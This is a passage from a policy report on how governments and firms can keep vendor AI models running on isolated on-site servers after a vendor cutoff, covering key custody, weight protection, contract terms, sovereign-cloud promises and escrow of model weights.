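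Batteries and a generator would prevent many restarts. Google's certified server for connected Gemini draws at most 11 kilowatts, so backup power costs little compared with the machine. Backup power would not prevent restarts caused by a failed chip or by a security fix that takes effect only after a reboot.

What happens then depends on where the key is. The table assumes that the drives hold an encrypted copy of the weights and that a power outage stops the server on the first day of a cutoff.

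| Where the key is | After the power cut | What could stop the model later |
|---|---|---|
| On the vendor's key server | The model does not return | It has already stopped |
| In a key device on site | The model restarts once the device approves the server | Failure of the device, or a repair that changes the measurements |
| On site, with an expiry date | The model restarts | The expiry date |
| Held jointly | The model restarts if enough holders can act without the vendor | A holder who refuses or cannot be reached |

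#### A key server run by the vendor

This arrangement gives the vendor the most control. The vendor can log every release of the key and refuse any request that looks odd. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when a machine needs the key. If the vendor makes that connection by hand, the customer needs help from the vendor's staff for every restart, even when relations are good. During a cutoff, the vendor would only have to leave the key request unanswered, without doing anything to the customer's machine.

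The same paper describes a key server that runs inside the protected memory, so that the key never leaves it. This could work on site without a link to the vendor. But some current systems have no safe place to save the key while the power is off, so the key server can never be turned off. If it stops, the key is lost and the vendor has to supply the model again. If the vendor let a running key server pass the key to a restarted one, the customer could reduce this risk by keeping key servers in two or three buildings, each with its own power.

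#### A key device on site

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant box that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. If the module held the key to the weights and could check attestations itself, the customer could restart the model at any time. Reading and decrypting a terabyte of weights at five gigabytes a second takes a little over three minutes, so a restart might interrupt service only briefly.

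Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if someone other than the vendor controls the key server and only software rules protect it, that party could decrypt the weights. The vendor would therefore insist on strong hardware and on controlling the device's rules, though it could no longer reach the device to change them.

The device releases the key only to software whose measurements are on a list signed by the vendor. If the customer installs a security fix that changes those measurements, the model won't load until the vendor signs a new list, which it might not be allowed to do during a cutoff. The customer could then have to choose between installing the fix and running the model. If someone finds a flaw in an approved version of the loading program, the vendor should withdraw approval, because an attacker could use that version to get at the weights. But the vendor can't send that instruction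 to an isolated device.

The device can also break, or erase its keys because it wrongly detects tampering. A site with only one device has replaced its dependence on the vendor with dependence on that device. It needs a second device with the key already loaded, because the vendor may be the only one able to load it.

#### A key with an expiry date

A key with an expiry date is the obvious compromise. The customer can restart freely for a fixed period, and the copy stops working if the vendor does not renew the key. The customer's protection depends on how often the vendor renews. If the vendor replaces a twelve-month key once a year, a cutoff at a random moment would leave the customer with six months on average, and possibly only a day. If the vendor issued a new twelve-month key every month, at least eleven months would remain.

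An expiry date also requires a clock that both sides trust. Google's connected server gets the time from Google, but an isolated site has to keep its own clock. The vendor will want a clock that the customer can't turn back, and the customer should ask what happens if it fails or jumps forward.

Google Cloud Dedicated, which is run by local partners such as S3NS in France, has a similar time limit. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, reports that the partner can keep the system running for up to 12 months with no connection to Google, and can block updates. Google plans to offer Gemini on this cloud but has not said when. A buyer should get written confirmation that the 12 months will apply to Gemini and not only to the cloud software beneath it. The buyer should also ask what causes the limit, because an expired certificate would stop the system on a known day, while software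 that stopped receiving fixes might keep running at greater risk.

Google will also let customers and partners keep root encryption keys outside its infrastructure, according to 葉. As with Microsoft's similar offer, these keys control access to data, not to the model.

#### A key held jointly

Cryptographers can split a key so that, for example, any two of three holders can use it but one alone learns nothing. If the vendor is one of only two holders and both are needed, it can block a restart just as if it held the whole key. The customer gains continuity only if some combination of holders works without the vendor, such as the customer and an independent third party, as in weight escrow. The holders should combine their parts only inside the protected memory, since anyone who saw the complete key could unseal the weights. A restart must wait until the necessary holders are reached, which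 could take several hours on a holiday weekend.

### What the sellers have published

Connected Gemini is the clearest case, because Google's 30-minute limit on lost contact lets Google control whether the model runs, wherever the key is stored. Customers set up the model with Google Cloud commands, and during the preview they could specify only a Google region in Los Angeles, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints*.

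The air-gapped version could plausibly store the key to the weights in a device on site. Its software arrives on portable storage, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists Gemini Pro and Flash, a key management service and hardware security modules among the parts authorised for secret American defence work. The site therefore has the equipment to store a key locally. But the key service and modules also protect customers' own data, and the list does not link either to the weights. The method is not public, as Google Cloud restricts its page on controlling the modules' keys to approved operating partners.

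It is not public for Cirrascale's Gemini server either, and the available hints are discouraging. Besides the remarks to VentureBeat about volatile memory, a Network World article reposted by longform.social describes the model as "not stored on a hard drive". Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, may have meant only that the drives hold no readable copy. If they hold no encrypted copy either, the customer could not restart the model even with the key. Cirrascale's announcement, *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful* (LaPan, 2026), offers the model connected or fully air-gapped but does not explain how it restarts.

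There is little need to lock the weights on Microsoft's disconnected Foundry Local when the customer brings an open-weight model, because the weights aren't secret. With Mistral and Cohere, any locking depends on what each customer negotiates.

A seller's answer should name the software version, since these products change often. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google added new Nvidia systems and security changes to its air-gapped platform in October 2026. Besides the day-long shutdown already suggested, a thorough test would include replacing a part, restarting with certificates that are several months old, and setting the clock to just before and just after any expiry date. The customer should arrange this with the seller beforehand, because some of these steps could look like tampering and lock the machine.

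### How well the seal holds against the machine's owner

The usual standard for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND. It defines five security levels by the kind of thief each should keep out, from amateurs at level 1 to the most capable states at level 5. The report recommends levels 4 and 5 for models with dangerous capabilities, and at those levels it strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) gives the same advice, but it is not an independent source, because its chief executive co-wrote the RAND report and the company sells security research to AI developers.

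Developers have since adopted part of this. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes confidential virtual machines and attestation as protecting both the weights and prompts. The 2025 design, which Anthropic helped write, is a sketch and does not describe a product. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch services built this way by mid-2027. Those services would run in data centres that the developers choose, where the weights are easier to protect than in a customer's building.

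According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top levels require the protected hardware to resist physical attack, generate and store the key to the weights internally, and run only audited and signed code. A vendor can arrange the last two on a customer's site, but the first is much harder because the customer has the machine to itself for years.

In autumn 2025, several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection on some current Intel and AMD processors. One team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also obtained keys that processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine appear protected. This also weakened the protection of Nvidia's AI chips, because that protection relies partly on the processor's.

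Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. Nvidia said that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to its chips. Relying on physical security is reasonable for a cloud company, which can keep strangers out of its data centre, but it doesn't help a vendor when the possible attacker is the customer who controls the building and its guards.

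Vendors can add other defences, such as Cirrascale's tamper lock. Google collects the serial numbers of the server and its drives before installation, which would let it check that a request comes from a machine it knows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for many copies, so that someone who breaks into one customer's copy can't open all the others. They also warn that a thief can keep an encrypted file for years, hoping that someone leaks the key or breaks the encryption. A former customer could do the same, so a vendor may ask for the drives back when a contract ends.

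Extracting the weights is not a sensible fallback for a customer facing a cutoff. A government laboratory might be able to extract them from a particular server, but only if the hardware had a known weakness and the laboratory avoided triggering a lock that destroys its only working copy. Doing so would also break the laboratory's agreement with a vendor whose next model it may want. If the server is off and its key is in another country, the server contains no readable weights to extract.

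### The better the seal, the weaker the guarantee

Protecting the vendor's weights conflicts with letting the customer keep the model running independently. The hardware can't be relied on to stop a determined owner, so the vendor's best protection is to keep the key elsewhere and release it only when necessary. But a customer without the key can't restart the model alone. Any arrangement that lets the customer do so also leaves the key, or the means of obtaining it, in the customer's country, where an attacker has time to work on it.

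Chips that could resist physical attack would ease the conflict, because a vendor could leave the key on site at less risk. But a vendor or government that wants to be able to switch off a copy if the customer misuses it will still want an expiry date or a distant key server, however strong the hardware is.

The conflict is worst for the most capable models. Under RAND's levels, the weights that could do the most harm if stolen need the tightest protection, and the home state is also most likely to restrict these models. A customer asking for a model like Mythos 5 should therefore expect the least control over the key.

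A vendor that refuses to leave the key to its newest model on site might agree to leave the key to the previous one. A model loses commercial value as newer ones overtake it, and a leak of its weights often becomes less dangerous once rivals or open-weight models can do the same things. The customer would use the newer model day to day and keep the older one sealed but ready to start from a local key. After a cutoff, the customer would lose the newer model at the next restart and fall back on one perhaps a year older. It would need enough chips to run the older model, and would have to start it regularly to check that the key still works.

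## Writing the contract, and the leverage the vendor keeps

A sealed server with its own key can start without the vendor's help, but the contract largely determines whether the customer may lawfully use it and how long it stays useful. A vendor can hold three kinds of leverage over a copy of its model on someone else's premises. Technical leverage is the power to stop the copy, for example by letting its key expire. Legal leverage means that the copy runs, but using it breaches the licence or a government order. Commercial leverage means that the copy runs lawfully, but the vendor withholds the next model, repairs and staff.

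A contract can completely remove the vendor's technical leverage by requiring an on-site key that never expires. It can narrow legal leverage, but an agreement between a ministry and a company can't bind the company's government. It can do least about commercial leverage, because courts rarely force a company to keep developing software for a customer it no longer wants, and a government order may forbid the company from doing so.

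### The terms to negotiate

Vendors negotiate contracts for isolated models in private, so the nearest public guide is the terms of their cloud services. Under its standard customer agreement, AWS can change or discontinue any service. With some exceptions, it promises at least 12 months' notice before it withdraws an important function that the customer is using.

Leicht considers developers' standard terms too unreliable for something a country depends on, because young companies set them while still experimenting with prices and products. He wants governments to sign long-term framework agreements with developers. These agreements would also set conditions for private firms' contracts.

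The second column of the table below shows the opening offer a buyer should expect. It combines public cloud terms with common practice in business software and does not represent any particular vendor's terms.

| Term | Likely opening offer | What to ask for | What the vendor keeps if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of licence | A fixed term of a few years, renewable at the vendor's price | A perpetual licence for each installed version, or a term that extends itself during a cutoff | The power to end lawful use by not renewing |
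| Use after termination | Stop at once and delete or return every copy | A right to keep using the installed version, unless the customer's own serious breach ended the contract | The power to make continued use unlawful |
| New versions | Whatever the vendor chooses to release for on-site use | Each new version within a fixed number of months of its public release | Control over how far the copy lags |
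| Support and spare parts | Help and replacements on request, for as long as the customer pays | Spares on site, trained local staff, repair manuals and fixes approved in advance | Control over how long a broken machine stays down |
| Usage metering | Payment by volume, with regular reports to the vendor | A flat fee, or a local meter that can't block the model | A claim of breach, or a stoppage, when reports don't arrive |
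| Audit | Inspection of records and premises | Inspection by an agreed auditor with host-state clearance, only to count copies and check seals | Grounds to terminate if a secret site refuses entry |
| Acceptable use | A policy that the vendor can change | The policy as it stood at signature, with arbitration before any suspension | A say in what the customer does with the model |
| Liability | A cap of about a year's fees, with nothing for lost business or for obeying the law | A higher cap for deliberate withdrawal, and a refund of prepaid fees after any cutoff | A cheap way out |
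| Suspension required by law | Immediate suspension, as wide as the vendor thinks necessary | Notice, the narrowest suspension the order allows, and a licence that survives it | Freedom to do more than the order requires |

The right to keep using the model after termination probably matters most. A perpetual licence gives little protection if the vendor can terminate the contract and the buyer must then delete the model. A buyer should list every way the contract can end, including expiry, breach, insolvency, a sale of the vendor, a government order and termination for the vendor's convenience, and settle whether the right to use the model survives each one.

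The choice of court affects the consequences of a breach. If the contract requires disputes to be heard in California, the vendor can ask a judge there to forbid further use of the model. A foreign ministry might ignore the ruling, since the law broadly protects states' property from enforcement, but a company with assets in America would have to obey.

Sanctions can cause a breach that neither side intended. If they forbid the vendor to accept the customer's money, the customer falls behind on its fees, and an ordinary contract then lets the vendor terminate. The contract should suspend the duty to pay while the vendor can't lawfully accept payment, or let the customer pay into a blocked account.

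If the clause on new versions promises only "the latest version available for on-premises use", the vendor can comply without releasing any new version for that use. The clause should also cover the inference software, the filters and the vendor's signed approval for the key device.

The model's licence provides only part of the customer's protection against commercial leverage. Leicht recommends that customers stay free to change vendors, which for a sealed server requires the right to wipe the machine after a cutoff and load another developer's model. Without that right and the technical means to use it, the customer may own an expensive server that accepts only software its former vendor has approved.

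#### What a strong customer obtained

Israel's government won unusually strong terms in Project Nimbus, its 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon. The companies cannot suspend or withdraw Israel's access, according to an investigation excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They also agreed to send Israel coded signals, hidden in payments, after disclosing Israeli data to foreign courts or investigators. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

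The contract lets the government make "any use" of the services in the supplier's catalogue, as Privacy International's *Big Tech’s bind with military and intelligence agencies* reports. Google had told its staff that the project was not aimed at sensitive military or intelligence work, but an internal report acknowledged that Google could not restrict what the government moved to its cloud.

Microsoft kept more control over its own Israeli business. On 25 September 2025 it announced that it was blocking Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, from a cloud service used for surveillance of Palestinians. Lawfare took this as evidence that companies as well as governments can use "kill switches". Microsoft continued to supply other services to the Israeli military.

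A buyer with enough money and determination can therefore get a vendor to give up control over acceptable use, but few buyers of AI models will have Israel's bargaining position. Even the Nimbus terms bind only Google and Amazon, so they would not protect Israel from an American order.

### An invented contract

Suppose a European health ministry signs a four-year contract with an American vendor, starting on 1 January 2027, for €5 million a year. The ministry owns two air-gapped servers. A key device on site holds keys that never expire, so the ministry can restart the model after a power cut without contacting anyone. The vendor promises to deliver a new version every January and July and to make repairs within two days.

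Two other clauses look routine. One lets either side terminate if a law or order prevents it from performing the contract for more than 90 days. The other requires the ministry to stop using the model when the contract ends.

On 1 March 2028 the United States forbids the vendor to supply the ministry with software, parts or help. The model keeps running, because the vendor has no technical leverage.

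At the end of May the vendor terminates the contract, perhaps because its lawyers fear that leaving the licence in place counts as supply. The ministry breaches the contract every time it uses the model after that, but it carries on because the vendor would struggle to enforce a judgment against a state. The contractor that runs the ministry's servers, however, also does business in America, where it is exposed to legal action by the vendor, so it withdraws its engineers.

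Commercial leverage takes effect on the first day of the order, but the ministry has no reason to notice until something is due. The July version does not arrive. In September a chip fails, one server stops, and the ministry has no spare. It can't claim damages, because the contract excludes losses that result from obeying the law.

Better drafting could have prevented some of these problems. If the right to use the installed version had survived termination, the vendor's notice in May would not have put the ministry in breach, and the contractor would have had less to fear. A spare server already registered with the key device would have covered the failure in September. No clause could have made the vendor deliver the July version in violation of the order.

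### What Microsoft and Amazon promise in Europe

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, binding the American parent company and all its subsidiaries. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) wrote in *One year on* that Microsoft had done so.

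Microsoft also planned for losing in court and having to suspend services. European partners would take over, with the legal right to use backup copies of its code that Microsoft would store in Switzerland. Its president, Brad Smith, said these arrangements would apply "if we ever find ourselves losing", according to Fortune. He also told an Atlantic Council event that a suspension order was "exceedingly unlikely". Microsoft has since launched a partnership for crises with Delos Cloud, the SAP subsidiary that runs a German government cloud on Microsoft's technology.

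The promise has three gaps that matter for AI. First, it commits Microsoft to fight an order, but not to keep the service running while it does so. Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline within hours of its letter, long before any court could have ruled, and Microsoft publicly describes the partners stepping in only when a court requires a suspension. Second, the promise covers only contracts with national governments and the Commission, so a city, a hospital or a bank would have to negotiate its own. Third, Microsoft describes the Swiss deposit as code and doesn't mention model weights. A partner with the cloud software but no weights could restore a ministry's databases but not run a GPT model.

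Meinhardt and colleagues say that both AWS and Microsoft have committed to contest suspension orders, but Amazon's own terms are weaker. In the contract for its European Sovereign Cloud, AWS (2025) agrees to challenge demands for customers' data that conflict with EU law or are too broad. Neither the main body of the contract nor AWS's *European Digital Sovereignty FAQs* contains an equivalent promise about orders to stop the service.

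Amazon relies instead on a cloud that could run without its American parent. AWS says it is designed to operate "independently and indefinitely". Its EU-based staff must follow EU and national law under their terms of employment. They will have their own access to a replica of the source code, according to Amazon's *AWS unveils new sovereign controls and governance structure*.

AWS's binding commitments are narrower than the word "indefinitely" suggests. If the cloud loses its connections outside the EU, AWS promises that customers can still retrieve their data, that local staff can run and support the services, and that it will keep meeting its security obligations. AWS must give 12 months' notice before closing the region, unless it must close it to comply with the law, in which case customers get as much notice as is "reasonably practicable". The wording does not limit this exception to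 European law.

AWS teams elsewhere also continue to develop the services, according to AWS's *Design approach*. Amazon could therefore give up technical leverage over this cloud and keep commercial leverage.

#### What the promises admit

A company has no reason to promise to fight orders that can't reach it. Meinhardt and colleagues read the companies' promises to fight such orders as an admission, sometimes explicit, that sovereignty controls do not take a cloud out of American jurisdiction. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that data hosted in France would stay beyond the reach of American authorities.

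Lawfare finds that wherever a country relies on American providers, the American government can still cut off services and obtain data. Amazon's promise to resist disclosure addresses only the government's power to obtain data.

Tech Policy Press' *Kill switch shield and the recurring erosion of trust in US tech* calls Microsoft's approach a "Kill-Switch Shield", which changes how the company governs its European business but not who owns it or its code. That description is fair, but the promise still has some value. A vendor that must sue may win a temporary block on the order, and a government may hesitate to issue an order it expects to defend in court. Where the law allows, a customer could make the promise more useful by requiring the vendor to ask for a block before suspending anything. The contract could also have the European partner step in after a fixed number of hours offline,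 whatever the cause.

### The dispute over European defence clouds

The Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a Brussels think tank, warned in an April 2026 study that a "kill switch" threatens European defence agencies. FOTI examined the EU's 27 members and Britain, and found that 23 of the 28 appeared to rely on American technology for national security systems. It put 16 at high risk, including Germany, Poland and Britain, and seven at medium risk because European contractors had built their systems on American clouds. It rated only Austria as lower risk and lacked enough information to rate the other four.

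FOTI's researchers looked through procurement notices for larger contracts and searched defence websites for the names of American cloud companies, according to *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* (Desmarais, 2026). They consider the result conservative because many contracts are secret. This method can show that a ministry buys from Microsoft, but not which of the ministry's systems would fail without Microsoft, or how soon.

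FOTI's director, Cori Crider, cites two precedents. In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Microsoft has said it never suspended services to the court itself. The same year the American company Maxar restricted Ukraine's access to satellite images after Washington paused intelligence sharing. Both cases show that American companies will cut off foreign users for political reasons, but the companies hosted those services themselves, so the precedents don't show what would happen to an isolated system.

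FOTI's conclusion about isolated systems is more cautious than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. In a passage quoted by Sawers (2026) in *Europe’s armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds*, FOTI writes that even "nominally air-gapped" systems need regular updates and American maintenance. If sanctions stopped the maintenance, the systems' long-term reliability and safety would be at risk. This leverage is commercial and takes effect over months or years.

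Tobias Bacherle, a researcher at FOTI, cited a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would work for up to 30 days after sanctions, until its licences expired. The estimate would be more alarming if it applied to isolated systems, because the vendor would then have technical leverage that took effect on a known date. But the published account does not name a product, and Sweden is one of the four countries that FOTI could not rate. A defence ministry can check its own position by finding out when each licence on its isolated network expires and what the software does after that.

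Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon did not immediately reply when Euronews asked about their sovereign clouds. American providers generally say these clouds are beyond the US government's reach, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US cloud dominance a risk to European security*. Crider calls the products "sovereign-washing" because sanctions would stop the companies from updating them. The Dutch institute Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (February 2026) had already found that American sovereign clouds fail to resolve European concerns about continuity of service.

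Amazon's design and Microsoft's promises at least partly address the risk of an abrupt shutdown. They offer less protection against a long loss of updates, although staff or partners with the source code could presumably write some fixes.

Many of the defence officials responsible for these systems would still rather keep them. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require European technology for the most critical government systems. European defence officials told the Financial Times that a hasty switch could weaken their countries' defences (InternetUA, *Військові ЄС виступили проти відмови від американських оборонних технологій*, 2026). People the newspaper interviewed estimated that the US is eight to ten years ahead in cloud and AI platforms for defence. In the same month, September 2026, AWS became the first cloud provider approved to handle sensitive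 data for all NATO members (Tucker, *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*, 2026).

Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, offered a more practical test. She said Europe need not own every component of its AI infrastructure, but must make sure that nobody can switch off a critical one. An isolated copy with a permanent local key could pass that test even though its owner still depended on an American company for the next version.

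### Why vendors want to keep some leverage

Vendors have good reasons to resist some of these requests. American and European laws protect a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor that installed weights abroad without confidentiality, audit and deletion clauses would find it harder to sue anyone who later obtained them.

Vendors also want to prevent misuse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Brad Smith justified the block on Unit 8200 by saying Microsoft does not let anyone use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians and has applied this rule in every country for more than two decades. Microsoft acted after the Guardian exposed the programme. If the same software had been running on an isolated site with a permanent key, Microsoft could have ended the contract and withheld updates, but the surveillance could have continued.

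Finally, a vendor has to obey the law of its home state. If it promised to keep supplying a customer despite a valid order to stop, keeping that promise would expose its staff to penalties, and a court at home would be unlikely to enforce the promise.

These reasons justify different kinds of leverage. To protect its secrets, a vendor needs a strong seal and enforceable terms, but not an expiry date. To obey a government order, it needs the freedom to stop supplying the customer, but not the power to stop a copy it has already delivered. If it lacks that power, its government can't make it switch the copy off. Misuse is the best argument for technical leverage, because a customer determined to misuse a model may ignore both the contract and the courts. That argument is strong for a model that can find ways into other countries' computer networks, but weak for one that summarises planning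 applications. A buyer of the second kind of model can reasonably offer audits, a fixed list of forbidden uses and a duty to return the drives in exchange for a permanent local key.

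## Putting weights in escrow with a third party

A vendor that won't give a foreign customer a permanent key might leave one with a third party both sides trust. Software companies already make such arrangements. *Software Escrow* (Ryan and Sweet, 2024) dates the practice to the 1980s, when businesses were coming to rely on outside suppliers' programs and wanted protection in case a supplier failed. There is no public record of a leading AI vendor putting a closed model's weights in escrow for a customer, so anyone who wants this has to adapt the arrangements used for ordinary software.

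### How source-code escrow works

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change, and then convert it into a form that only computers use. Vendors usually sell the converted form, which customers can run but can't repair. Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits the source code with an independent agent, who gives it to the customer if a release condition is met.

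The vendor, the customer and the escrow agent all sign the escrow agreement. Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from a British escrow firm, says the deposit should include not just the code but also instructions for building the program, manuals, passwords for cloud accounts, and a list of every outside component. The vendor also has to keep the deposit current. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* requires the vendor to make the first deposit within 20 business days and to deposit another copy after each new release.

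Someone should then check that the deposit works. Iron Mountain, an American records company whose escrow business later became part of Escode, sold four levels of test, described in its *Escrow verification services FAQ*. Engineers check that the deposit is complete, rebuild the program, compare the result with the version the customer already uses, and finally run it. Each level costs more than the one before, and many customers pay for none.

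A standard contract from NCC Group, which then owned the business now called Escode, released the code under any of four conditions: the vendor became insolvent, ceased trading, failed to maintain the software, or sold the rights to a company that wouldn't take on the escrow obligations. Customers can negotiate other conditions. Escode's *IDG research*, an interview with two of Iron Mountain's escrow specialists, mentions contracts that release the code if a founder dies or leaves, or if the vendor starts competing with the customer.

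To obtain a release, the customer notifies the agent, who tells the vendor and gives it a period to object. If the vendor doesn't reply, the agent releases the deposit. If the vendor objects, the agent normally keeps the deposit. Frank McGinn, a lawyer who worked with Iron Mountain, said customers wrongly expect the agent to decide who is right, when its role is to wait for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge. Some agreements send the dispute to an independent expert, according to Al Tamimi & Company's *Software escrow*.

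Small administrative failures can also delay a release. A request stalls if the customer's named contact has left the company. Escode's *What you need to know about the software escrow release process* adds that the agent won't release anything until it has received all its fees, though any party may pay them. A customer that fears sanctions should pay years ahead, because its bank might later refuse to send the money.

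### How often deposits come out, and whether they work

Releases are rare. NCC told Out-Law (2010), a legal news service, that it made "no more than about 50 a year" from 8,000 agreements, or about 0.6 per cent. The number rose by 150 per cent in 2009, during the recession. NCC would not give the figure, but a rise of that size from 50 releases would mean about 125.

At 0.6 per cent a year, a customer would have about a 6 per cent chance of needing its deposit over ten years. That rate reflects how often small software companies fail or neglect their products, so it can't be used to predict how often a government will order a cutoff. It also leaves out cases in which the agreement worked without a release. John Boruvka, who ran Iron Mountain's escrow business, said the threat of a release helps customers get their complaints taken seriously.

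The evidence on whether deposits work is more worrying. *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (Iron Mountain, 2009) reported that 66 per cent of deposits were incomplete and 92 per cent required further input from programmers. In an undated FAQ, Iron Mountain puts the first figure at more than 76 per cent and says that 38 per cent of the deposits it verified had no build or configuration instructions.

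These numbers come from a company that sold the remedy, and they probably describe only the deposits it was paid to examine, about half of the total by Boruvka's account. An incomplete deposit may also be repairable, but after a cutoff the developer may not be there to help, so the 92 per cent figure matters even if it is somewhat too high. No escrow firm seems to have published how many released deposits its customers got running.

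Weights avoid one common cause of failure because nobody has to rebuild them from source code. But they depend heavily on the software around them, which a stranger would find hard to reconstruct. Customers have often solved this problem by hiring the people who wrote the software. Escode's *7 myths about software escrow debunked* reports that more than half of the companies asked about recent escrow releases had hired former programmers from the failed vendor. A foreign ministry could do the same if an AI developer went bankrupt, but if an American order triggered the release, most of those engineers would be breaking the law by helping.

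### Bankruptcy and section 365(n)

Under American law, a bankrupt company, or the trustee running it, can reject contracts it no longer wants to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court decided that a customer could lose its technology licence this way. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets the customer either treat the licence as over and claim damages, or keep its rights to the licensed intellectual property for the rest of the term, including any extension it was entitled to.

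The bankrupt vendor no longer has to maintain or update the product, but a customer that keeps its rights must still pay full royalties, with no deduction for the lost support. If the contract entitles the customer to a copy, the trustee must hand over any copy it holds when the customer asks in writing. The trustee also must not interfere with the customer's right to get a copy from someone else, such as an escrow agent. Lawyers therefore draft the licence and the escrow agreement together, and *Strategies Relating to the U.S. Bankruptcy Laws and Information Technology* (Westermeier, 2010) treats the two as parts of one problem.

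The section protects only what the Bankruptcy Code defines as intellectual property, which includes trade secrets, patented inventions and works protected by American copyright, but not trademarks. No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. Copyright is a doubtful basis, because American law requires a human author and the weights are set by a training process. Trade secrecy is a much better basis. A closed model's weights are valuable because rivals don't have them, and the vendor guards them closely. The inference software should qualify as both a trade secret and a copyrighted work.

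Even if a court disagreed about the weights, the customer could also cite *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a trademark case in which the Supreme Court held that rejecting a contract is a breach and does not take back rights the vendor has already granted. That ruling would support continued use of an installed copy, though it might not support the release of a copy from escrow.

Section 365(n) preserves rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy filing, so the customer's licence should take effect on signature, even if the customer may use the deposit only after a release. A licence that begins on release might come too late. The contract should also price the licence separately from support, or the customer may end up paying for both while receiving only the licence. A clause that releases the deposit merely because the vendor has filed for bankruptcy could be challenged,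 since the Code overrides many terms that penalise a company for being insolvent. It is safer to make release depend on the vendor failing to deliver or maintain the model.

All this applies to vendors that go through bankruptcy in the United States. A customer of Mistral would need to ask a French lawyer.

### What escrow firms sell as "AI escrow"

Several escrow firms now advertise AI escrow. Escode says its service secures model weights, descriptions of the training data, and training settings, so that a business can keep a model running without its developer. This could work well when the developer owns the model, as a small medical-imaging company might.

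Many AI products are built on another company's closed model, and the deposit for these products contains much less. Escode's list for them includes keys that give access to the underlying model. These keys connect to the vendor's service, so they would be useless after a cutoff.

The Dutch firm Codekeeper is more explicit. Its page *AI escrow. Secure your AI stack end to end* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the platforms it covers, but the FAQ states that customers can't deposit the weights of a model they use through a provider. They can deposit the prompts, workflows and deployment settings they have built around the model, and any fine-tuned versions (trained further on their own examples) that belong to them. The option to deposit fine-tuned versions is of limited use, because a vendor that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer normally keeps those weights too.

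Neither firm publicly names a leading AI vendor that has deposited a closed model. A confidential deposit may exist, but a buyer should assume that "AI escrow" means a copy of its own work until the agent produces a deposit certificate that lists the weights.

That more limited service still helps a customer move to another model faster, because its prompts and workflows are on file. Codekeeper charges from $599 a month for one application, plus a $499 setup fee, and from $1,019 a month with up to four trial rebuilds a year. Its most expensive plan keeps a failed product's servers paid for and running for an agreed period. That would help if the supplier stopped paying its cloud bill, but not if the cloud company were ordered to cut the customer off.

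Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* also covers supplier failures other than bankruptcy. It suggests releasing the deposit if the vendor withdraws a model without enough notice, raises prices beyond a set limit, restricts access to fine-tuned models, or lets performance fall below an agreed level. Neither its list nor Escode's includes a government order.

### What researchers have proposed

There seems to be no published plan for placing a closed frontier model in escrow for release to a foreign government. Leicht's proposals for importing AI rely on long-term contracts and secure data centres at home. Microsoft's deposit in Switzerland is the closest existing arrangement, but it contains cloud code rather than model weights. A few research papers on other questions come close to such a plan.

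*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers escrow as a way for the United States to make its promises about AI believable. The US would give a third party money, or perhaps AI chips, and lose them if it broke those promises. It might keep the chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely in the meantime. The paper argues that any politically acceptable deposit would probably be too small to change American behaviour, and that a powerful US might take it back. The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed the attempt.

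A vendor that hands over weights, unlike money or chips, always has another copy. The deposit therefore does the vendor no harm until someone releases or steals it, and destroying it would hurt only the customer. The home state gets what it wants by preventing the release, so it doesn't need to recover the file.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Access to advanced chips would be the main reason to join. Allies that helped pay for a model would have a stronger claim to a copy than customers do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware-enforced custody of weights could support international commitments about who may use a model. Both ideas are compatible with escrow, though neither is a plan for it.

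The design below is therefore extrapolated from software practice and the key arrangements that vendors use on sealed machines. Nobody has shown that it works for a frontier model.

### What the deposit would have to contain

The deposit has to let people who have never met the vendor's engineers start the model on the customer's machines.

| Part | What it does | When the vendor must deposit it again |
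|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Hold what the model learned | With each new version |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbered fragments and back; with the wrong one, the model produces nonsense | With each new version |
| Inference software | Carries out the calculation on a particular type of chip | With each new version, and when the customer changes chips |
| Configuration | Records the model's layout, its number format and the way to mark up a prompt | With each new version |
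| Safety filters | Check requests and answers | Whenever the vendor updates them |
| Tests | Give fixed prompts and the answers the vendor's own machines produced | With each new version |
| Approvals and certificates | Let a sealed server accept the software | Before the old ones expire |
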